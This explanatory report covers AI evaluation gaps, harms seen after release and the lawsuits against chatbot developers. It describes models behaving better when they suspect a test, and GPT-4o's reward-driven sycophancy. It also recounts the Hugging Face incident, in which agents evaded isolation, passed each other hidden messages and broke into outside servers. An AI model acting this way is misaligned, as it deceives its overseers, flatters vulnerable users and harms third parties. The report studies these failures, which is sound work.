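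That missing estimate matters because a model could fail much more often in use than in testing. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation cases, its failure rate in the evaluation will be about 1.8%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real use, its failure rate there will be about 18%. If the model behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test, the 96% would not affect the score.

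Some experiments suggest that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes work in which removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien groups behaving better when tested with deliberately underperforming on capability tests, as ways for a model to appear less dangerous than it is.

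A failed alignment test keeps most of its value as evidence even if the model believed it was in a simulation, while a good score needs support from other evidence. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model thought nothing was real.

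The problem probably varies between tests. A blunt request for bomb-making instructions looks like a test to almost any reader, whereas Transluce's data on real conversations may make its simulated users harder to recognise. Testers can also measure directly whether models recognise a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested models as research assistants in a simulated AI company, checking both whether they sabotaged safety research and whether they could tell the simulation from real deployment.

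Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings so they can suppress its awareness of a test and see whether its behaviour changes, as testers did with Mythos Preview. Few outside evaluators have that access to commercial models. Reading a model's written reasoning requires less access, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

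## Harms observed after release

Testers have to decide in advance which harms to look for. Once hundreds of millions of people use a model, some run into problems that nobody tested for. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out a ChatGPT update on 24 April 2025, when the product had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case from Bloomberg in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT responded with slogans praising hunger.

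In a short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May and describes in more detail how the training went wrong. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's replies. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

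A small change in the weights given to training signals can make training favour flattery. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and users' ratings for the rest, the honest reply scores higher, with 0.74 against 0.66. If the main signal counts for 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, with 0.72 against 0.68.

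Most of the checks before launch looked favourable. The model did well on automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

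Some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model reported that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had discussed internally but hadn't explicitly asked them to look for. The company had to choose between their impressions and the favourable metrics, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

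The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on what users liked, as did the new reward signal. Futurism reported that Anthropic found a similar pattern with Claude, whose users gave higher ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs or judgement.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday and noticed by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed ChatGPT's system prompt late that night to reduce the effect, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The first users therefore had the update for up to five days. Flattery is easy to notice in ordinary conversations, which probably helped OpenAI find the problem quickly. A fault that appeared only when someone was in crisis could have lasted much longer. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it admitted that its release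 notes didn't give enough information about them.

Afterwards, the company made several changes to its launch process:

- It added tests for sycophancy.
- It promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and false statements as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good.
- It planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models early.
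- It promised to explain known limitations when announcing even small updates.

OpenAI followed through on the tests, and the GPT-5 card in August 2025 included sycophancy scores. It is less clear that the company now gives less weight to favourable user trials. In August 2026, it decided to release GPT-5.6 Sol despite a worse result on self-harm, again relying partly on a live trial. That trial measured the quality of replies, though, and OpenAI disclosed the conflicting results at launch.

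OpenAI also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use hadn't been a primary focus. But OpenAI had warned about emotional reliance in the GPT-4o system card eight months before the update.

### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress or attachment. The table converts these estimates into numbers of people, using the figure of more than 800 million weekly users that Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* and other reports cited at the time.

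| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI staff made these estimates by writing detailed descriptions of the signs, asking clinicians to review them, and searching live conversations for matches. The company warned that small differences in measurement could change the results considerably because such conversations are rare. Some of the matches will be false, and OpenAI did not publish what share.

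The three rows also overlap because one person can show several signs, so the total number of people in a given week is between 1.2 million and just under 3 million. Over a year it would be higher, unless the same people showed these signs every week.

These figures measure distress among users, not harm caused by the model. Someone who writes about a suicide plan may have made it before opening ChatGPT, and the reply may have helped them. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how often the replies were bad, what people did afterwards, and what they would have done without the chatbot. OpenAI reported that its October update had cut undesirable replies about self-harm by about 65% in live use, but it didn't give the rate before or after. If 2% of the 1.2 million people had received such a reply each week before the update, the number would have fallen from 24,000 to 8,400.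 If the rate had been 20%, both numbers would have been ten times as high.

Outcomes are difficult to infer even from a worrying conversation. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* notes that risk assessments are poor predictors of suicide or self-harm. Emotional attachment to ChatGPT is closer to an effect of the product, since it could not occur without ChatGPT, but it may do some users no harm.

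The estimates are most useful for showing how many vulnerable people a bad update could reach. If the rate of suicidal planning was the same in April 2025, when the sycophantic update was released, about 750,000 people showing signs of it used ChatGPT in a typical week. Nobody has published how many of them received harmful replies from that version.

### Later figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI gave no new estimates of distress in two later posts on the subject. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. At the October rates, about 1.35 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning and 630,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But the rates may have changed, and OpenAI had already cautioned that its later measurements might not be comparable.

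Anthropic has published figures that come closer to measuring harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer site from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for those that could distort a person's beliefs about reality, their values or their actions. About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs about reality. The study also found signs that beliefs about reality had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and actions in 0.018%.

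Although these shares are small, the researchers calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs about reality. By the same method, about 48,000 a day would show signs of actual distortion.

The 0.048% figure has a narrow margin of error (0.045% to 0.052%), but that range reflects the sample size, not possible mistakes in classifying the conversations. The researchers also couldn't follow people after they closed the chat. The figures can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, which count users instead of conversations and are based on different signs. People also use the two products differently. In 2025, Anthropic found that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of conversations with Claude.

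According to The Decoder, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic couldn't determine why. The users may have changed, or people may have become more willing to discuss sensitive subjects as they got used to AI. The increase therefore doesn't show that newer models behaved worse.

Measuring real use can improve training. Anthropic sampled another million conversations from March and April 2026 to study how people seek personal guidance. It identified situations where Claude was more likely to be sycophantic and created artificial training examples based on them. Claude Opus 4.7 was then sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice.

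### The Hugging Face incident

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 began in OpenAI's tests but affected an outside company and involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident's origins to the training of several research models in May. OpenAI had meant many of the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions, leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software.

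An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a service outage in early July didn't know about the messages or understand their significance. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed cybersecurity testing. By 8 July, agents had found another way to communicate.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit flaws in software. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Some agents searched for answers on other companies' systems instead of stopping. Starting on 11 July, they broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Some agents refused to take part, and others objected to particular tactics.

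Many of the agents already had the correct answer to their task. They kept going because they believed the grader also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI first described the main model as "an even more capable pre-release model" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). In August, it said the model was a research model never intended for public release.

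OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for these tests to measure what the models could do. It later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the test infrastructure. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using lessons from the incident.

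OpenAI based a test on the incident for the release of GPT-6 Astra. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second copy of the answer in a part of the system that the model wasn't supposed to attack. When allowed the most reasoning, Sol attacked the forbidden part in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI hadn't trained Astra on similar traps, so the result suggests that more general training against cheating carried over to this test.

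The test covers only two planted services, and OpenAI cautions that a score of zero doesn't mean Astra would respect every limit. The card also reports that in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra took malicious actions outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In OpenAI's simulations of internal coding work, Astra had fewer serious flags than Sol overall but was flagged more often for searching for credentials.

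The incident also led Anthropic to check its own records. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had reached other organisations' live systems. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the test systems connected to the internet.

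### What the public can and can't find out

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examines what developers publish about the effects of their models. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that several large technology companies founded in 2016. The report covers 13 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek but not xAI or Character.AI (Smith, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026). The table shows the progress the report found between 2025 and 2026.

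| Practice | Leading companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on use | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Supporting and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The first row has two ratings for other companies because the organisation's summary tables give different ratings. The ratings measure progress over a year, so a company rated as making "significant" progress may still disclose little.

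Information on use has improved the most. Companies that run their own services can study what people do with a model without revealing individual conversations, as Anthropic did with Claude. The public now knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Developers report child sexual abuse material, but Partnership on AI found that the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. Companies voluntarily share some security incidents, though they often overlook broader harm to users.

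Incident databases only partly fill this gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that documented incidents were increasing, and Particle.news' *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Finds Adoption Surging* (2026) gives the index's count for 2025 as 362. An incident is usually counted only if someone notices the harm, connects it with AI and makes it public, so a growing count can reflect more use or more attention. For example, if a harm occurs 1,000 times in each of two years but the share that becomes public rises from 5% to 10%, the count doubles from 50 to 100.

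The number of incidents is also a poor measure of harm. The GPT-4o update reached a very large number of people but could count as one incident, the same as a single case of fraud. Anthropic's one-week sample contained about 720 conversations with signs of distorted beliefs about reality, roughly twice the number of incidents the AI Index counted for all of 2025. Most of those conversations were probably less serious than the incidents in the index, but the comparison shows that little private harm is likely to become public.

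Press coverage is a biased sample of harms. It rarely includes slow harm, and journalists have much more to work with when a family shares chat records. A prominent case may also prompt other people to come forward, so reports can cluster even if the rate of harm is steady. Early reports can be incomplete, as OpenAI's first description of the Hugging Face incident was. Coverage is still valuable because reporters can find out what happened to someone after a conversation, which a developer's records rarely show.

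AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem for scams, fraud and blackmail. Individual cases are well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Chatbot developers know how many conversations contain warning signs but seldom learn what happened to the users. Reporters have documented some outcomes, but they don't know how many similar conversations ended well. Researchers could link conversations to outcomes by following users for several months, with their agreement to share their conversations and answer questions about their health.

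### What testing before release tends to miss

Tests before release are best at finding harms that appear in a single reply and break a clear rule, such as instructions for a weapon. They are more likely to miss harmful behavior that users like, because people may rate misleading replies highly. OpenAI could have caught the sycophancy of April 2025 before launch, and it had a test for sycophancy within four months.

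Rare harms are harder to detect in trials with real users. At OpenAI's estimated rates, a trial with 10,000 people would include about 15 with signs of suicidal planning in a given week and seven with possible signs of psychosis or mania. If one in ten of those 15 normally received a bad reply, a model that doubled the rate would raise the expected number of people receiving one from 1.5 to three. Chance could easily hide a difference that small. Simulated users can supply enough cases, but the results are useful only if they behave enough like real people in a crisis.

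OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes risks that become clear only across several conversations. For example, a person might express despair on Monday and ask an apparently harmless question on Thursday. ChatGPT can now keep short, temporary notes on earlier warning signs, which improved safe responses across conversations by 39% in OpenAI's tests on suicide and self-harm. The company didn't give the underlying rates. Testers can quickly simulate a week of messages, but they can't observe harm that builds up more slowly in real people, such as withdrawal from friends over a year.

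Tests of separate agents can also miss what happens when agents make contact with one another, especially if the testers assume that the agents are isolated. Developers can add simulations of groups, but they also have to monitor the tests themselves, because a dangerous experiment can do damage before it produces a score. The best evidence about slow harms such as dependence will have to come from people already using the product, so regularly publishing comparable rates of these harms after release is as important as publishing the card at launch.

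## Court cases over what was known and what could have been done

A court can order a company to hand over internal documents and make its staff answer questions under oath, which no outside tester can do, so lawsuits may eventually show what developers knew about harms before users suffered them. So far, the public record consists mostly of plaintiffs' allegations and the companies' replies.

### What plaintiffs have to prove

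Suppose a company's tests show that its chatbot often gives unsafe replies late in long conversations about suicide. The company releases the chatbot without mentioning the result, and a user dies after such a conversation. In California, where many of the cases against OpenAI are being heard, the user's family could use that result to argue failure to warn, design defect or negligence.

A strict liability claim for failure to warn requires the family to show that the company didn't adequately warn users of a danger that was known, or knowable from the science of the time. The test result is direct evidence that the company knew of the danger. A company that ran no test could still lose if existing research would have revealed the danger.

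The family can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the jury can weigh the design's risks against its benefits, considering how likely and severe the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, and what that design's costs and drawbacks would have been. Once the family has shown that the design caused the harm, the company has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. The release date matters because it affects which safer designs were feasible. In May 2024, a company could have used moderation filters and parental controls, but OpenAI didn't describe safe completions until August 2025.

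Negligence depends on what a reasonably careful company would have done. Common practice in an industry is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't settle the question. In 1932, an American court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried them. A chatbot developer therefore can't escape liability just by showing that its rivals' safeguards were equally weak.

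Courts differ on whether safeguards that a company adds after an injury can be used as evidence against it. California courts generally don't accept them as proof of negligence, so that companies aren't punished for making improvements, but have allowed them in strict liability cases since 1974. Federal courts exclude them as proof in both kinds of case, but may admit them if the company disputes that a safer design was feasible. The parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025 could therefore be admitted in one case and not in another.

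The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software. A maker can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went on sale or while the maker still controlled it. The standard is objective, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. Member states may limit this defence. The defence would be hard to use for emotional reliance, because OpenAI described that risk in a public document in 2024. It might succeed for a new kind of failure that appears only when many agents interact.

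### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, after using ChatGPT regularly for about seven months. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from letting his family see a warning sign.

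The complaint alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present a new model the next day. It also alleges that OpenAI then compressed months of planned safety tests into one week and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming. The complaint cites press reports, not internal records, for the one-week figure.

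OpenAI told the *Washington Post* in July 2024 that it hadn't cut corners on safety for GPT-4o, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It filed its answer to the family's lawsuit in November 2025. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, accused the company of ignoring the claim that it had rushed the model to market without full testing (Euronews, 2025).

Even if the family proves that OpenAI cut its tests short, they still have to connect this to Adam's death. The complaint quotes OpenAI's preparedness team as calling the process "squeezed", but that team tests for catastrophic risks. More time for those tests might have revealed nothing about long conversations with a suicidal teenager. The family's better argument is that OpenAI ran the wrong kind of test. In the GPT-5 system card, GPT-4o's perfect score on self-harm fell to 73.5% on a test that included longer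 conversations. The family infers from this that OpenAI had checked GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts. But the lower score was published in August 2025, so it doesn't show what OpenAI knew when it released GPT-4o in May 2024.

### Looser rules and flagged messages

The family also alleges that OpenAI loosened its rules on self-harm twice. Under guidelines from 2022, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests for self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI published the Model Spec, which told ChatGPT to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources, but not to "change or quit the conversation". According to the complaint, OpenAI then moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in February 2025. The family acknowledges that ChatGPT was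 still not supposed to encourage or enable self-harm.

OpenAI had defended this approach before the lawsuit. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that a member of OpenAI's safety team told the *New York Times* that the company deliberately trained ChatGPT not to cut off conversations about suicide, because users find being cut off jarring. ChatGPT was supposed to keep talking and direct them to resources such as helplines.

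The complaint probably overstates how strict the old rule was. The passage it quotes covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, not every mention of suicide. The complaint also states that the 2024 Model Spec still required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests. OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that it hadn't yet used the Model Spec in its current form for training, so the document may have had little effect on the model launched five days later.

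However, the family could win on design defect without showing that the old rule was better. A chatbot can stay in the conversation, refuse to give any practical details and keep directing the user to people who can help. The jury would have to decide whether OpenAI could have made GPT-4o do this reliably in 2024, and whether that would have made a difference.

The family's most specific evidence comes from OpenAI's own filters, which allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. According to the complaint, the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. It also alleges that OpenAI never stopped a conversation, even though ChatGPT routinely refused requests for copyrighted text.

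The comparison with copyright is only partly convincing, because a request for the full text of a book is much easier to recognise than a crisis. But OpenAI had more than a single ambiguous message to go on, because the flags on Adam's account had been increasing for months. The filters also made serious mistakes, and according to the complaint they gave the last photograph he sent a self-harm score of 0%. The hundreds of flags are good evidence that the company could have built a system to step in, though they don't prove that any employee knew about him.

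OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that these replies pointed him to crisis resources and people he trusted. The figure shows that one safeguard worked at least some of the time, but it also supports the family's argument that the system had repeatedly detected the danger.

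### OpenAI's wider defence

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company's filing cites his statements to the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. Under California law, the family must show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death, not that it was the only cause, so a user's earlier illness doesn't automatically clear the company.

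OpenAI also blames misuse, arguing that Adam needed a parent's consent to use ChatGPT and shouldn't have bypassed its protective measures. PolitiFact adds that the company's terms prohibit using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm. Misuse is a much stronger defence when the maker couldn't have foreseen it. OpenAI's ban shows that it expected some people to use ChatGPT this way, and the GPT-4 system card had discussed advice on self-harm in 2023.

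OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively. The company submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, and in December it reported that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed. The excerpts raise serious questions about the safeguards, but a reader would need the full conversations to judge how ChatGPT usually responded and whether its replies changed over time.

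### The coordinated California cases

An order of 3 February 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) coordinated *Raine* with 11 other lawsuits against OpenAI. The plaintiffs claim, among other things, that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Having one judge handle the shared questions avoids contradictory rulings and repeated disputes over the same documents.

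OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines and First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son, opposed it. The Raines had sued more than two months before any other plaintiff, so they had the most to lose from a delay. The order paused all 12 cases until a coordination trial judge was assigned. During the pause, the parties couldn't file motions over discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) or challenge the complaints. The order didn't address whether GPT-4o was defective.

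More families have sued since. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, from 1 December 2026, describes the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, and presents OpenAI's legal responsibility as still unsettled.

Judges have also made procedural and emergency rulings outside the coordinated proceeding. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) covers a lawsuit over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother. OpenAI asked the federal court to wait for the state case over her death, but the judge refused in April because he doubted that the state case would resolve every issue. The same day, before any decision on whether OpenAI was liable, a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account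 of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

Some lawsuits concern harmful advice unrelated to suicide. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. General warnings that chatbots make mistakes may help OpenAI more in this case, because adults can understand the danger of wrong medical information more easily than that of gradual emotional dependence.

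### The state attorneys general

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts. The lawsuits share lawyers and much of their text. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main allegation, which is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states point to statements to parents, the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings, and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research.

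Laws against misleading consumers differ between states, but an attorney general generally doesn't have to prove that a product caused a particular death. The states can instead compare OpenAI's advertising with what the company knew internally and with published test results. They also cite OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa makes a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

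Florida had sued in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman as a defendant and opens with "Not so", followed by a footnote to OpenAI's web page on parental controls. A misleading web page could hurt OpenAI in such a case even if the system card was accurate, because far more parents are likely to read the page.

### A duty to warn about a dangerous user

Lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University raise the question of whether an AI company must warn other people about a user, which is separate from whether it must warn users about its product. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, one woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have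 prevented the shooting.

The *Madison Askins complaint* (2026), a federal lawsuit over the same attack, alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could give advice on violence and weapons but had reduced its safety testing in the months before. It also alleges that ChatGPT failed to flag or report high-risk conversations. Knowing that its models sometimes gave dangerous advice would support a duty to test and build safeguards, but it wouldn't show that OpenAI knew about this particular person. To show that, the plaintiffs would need evidence from his account, such as alerts that staff saw or should have seen.

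Courts have good reasons to be cautious about such a duty. Since a 1976 court decision, California has required therapists to take steps to protect a patient's intended victim, but a therapist knows the patient and has professional training. A company with more than a billion users would have to rely on automated filters, and because genuine plans for mass violence are rare, most alerts would probably be false. A broad duty could therefore lead the company to report many innocent people to the police. Limiting the duty to specific threats that a human reviewer has confirmed would avoid much of this problem.

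### The Character.AI settlements

Before a court can apply product liability law to a chatbot, it has to decide whether the chatbot is a product. An important early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters. In May 2025, before any trial, the judge let most of the claims proceed.

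George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that classifying a chatbot as a product lets plaintiffs rely on well-developed rules on defects and warnings, and sometimes seek punitive damages. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes how courts have distinguished a chatbot's design, such as its default settings and missing safeguards, from the ideas in its individual messages. This distinction will be hard to apply to sycophancy, because training a model to seek approval is a design choice that users experience only through the messages.

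Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and several other families' cases. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and the settlements don't bind other courts. Plaintiffs can still cite the ruling as an example, but a California judge doesn't have to follow it.

### Whether candour protects a developer

A candid system card can help either side, depending on the legal question.

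| Question | How the card can help the developer | How the card can help the plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company warn users? | The company disclosed the danger | The company knew of the danger, and few users read the card |
| Was a safer design feasible? | The company explained why it rejected an alternative | An earlier model did better on the same test |
| Did the company take reasonable care? | The company ran tests and fixed faults | The company released the model despite a known fault |
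| Were its safety claims misleading? | The company published the product's limits | The company's advertising was more confident than its test results |

The card protects least against claims by ordinary users, because a warning has to reach the people at risk. Teenagers and their parents are very unlikely to read a hundred-page technical document. The card is more useful against a hospital or software company that builds its own product on the model, since such a customer can be expected to read it and warn its own users.

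OpenAI's August 2026 card disclosed a decline in GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on self-harm. This disclosure could help either side in a lawsuit. A plaintiff could cite the decline to prove that OpenAI knew of the problem and to argue that a safer model was already available. OpenAI could cite its published explanation to show that it had considered the problem before release. That explanation would be much less useful if internal records showed that staff had doubted it at the time.

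Lawyers can also cite a disclosure as evidence of more than it covers. Edelson PC quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" as evidence about Adam Raine's conversations, but OpenAI was describing the sycophantic update, which it began to roll out 13 days after he died. The complaint also relies on a blog post, published the day the family sued, in which OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The post is better evidence because it describes a general weakness, but OpenAI wrote only that it had learned this "over time", which doesn't establish whether the company knew before Raine died.

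Plaintiffs can demand internal test records during discovery, so leaving a bad result out of the model card doesn't hide it from a court. The omission protects a company mainly by making people less likely to sue. The larger danger is that a company will avoid running the test at all.

Suppose a company expects ten injury lawsuits, each with a 30% chance of costing it $10 million, for an expected cost of $30 million. A new test would reveal a fault, but the record of the result would raise the chance of losing each remaining case to 40%. If fixing the fault prevented two of the ten injuries, the expected cost would rise to $32 million. The company would save money only if the fix prevented more than a quarter of the injuries. A company that cared only about damages might therefore skip a test that would have prevented two injuries.

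The law partly corrects companies' incentive to avoid looking for dangers. They are liable for dangers they could have discovered, and a jury may see a decision not to look as a lack of reasonable care. In California, a company that consciously disregards users' safety can also face punitive damages. These rules work best when outside researchers have already shown how to test for a harm, because a company then can't easily argue that it had no way of knowing.

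The lawsuits haven't stopped OpenAI from publishing about safety. It published its mental health addendum two months after the Raines sued, and later added simulated conversations and separate results for teenagers. This may partly be a response to the lawsuits, since evidence of improvement helps a company defend its reputation. But its later posts on mental health did not include new estimates of users in distress. Neither the additions nor the missing estimates prove that fear of liability changed what OpenAI published.

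Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk to companies that discuss their mistakes in system cards. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports can't be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though the parties can still prove the facts by other means. System cards could get similar protection. But the Board is independent, whereas a developer writes its own card, and families would lose evidence they can now get without a long dispute over documents. A better compromise would protect a company's published analysis of a fault only if the company disclosed the fault promptly, and would leave test results and internal records available to the court.
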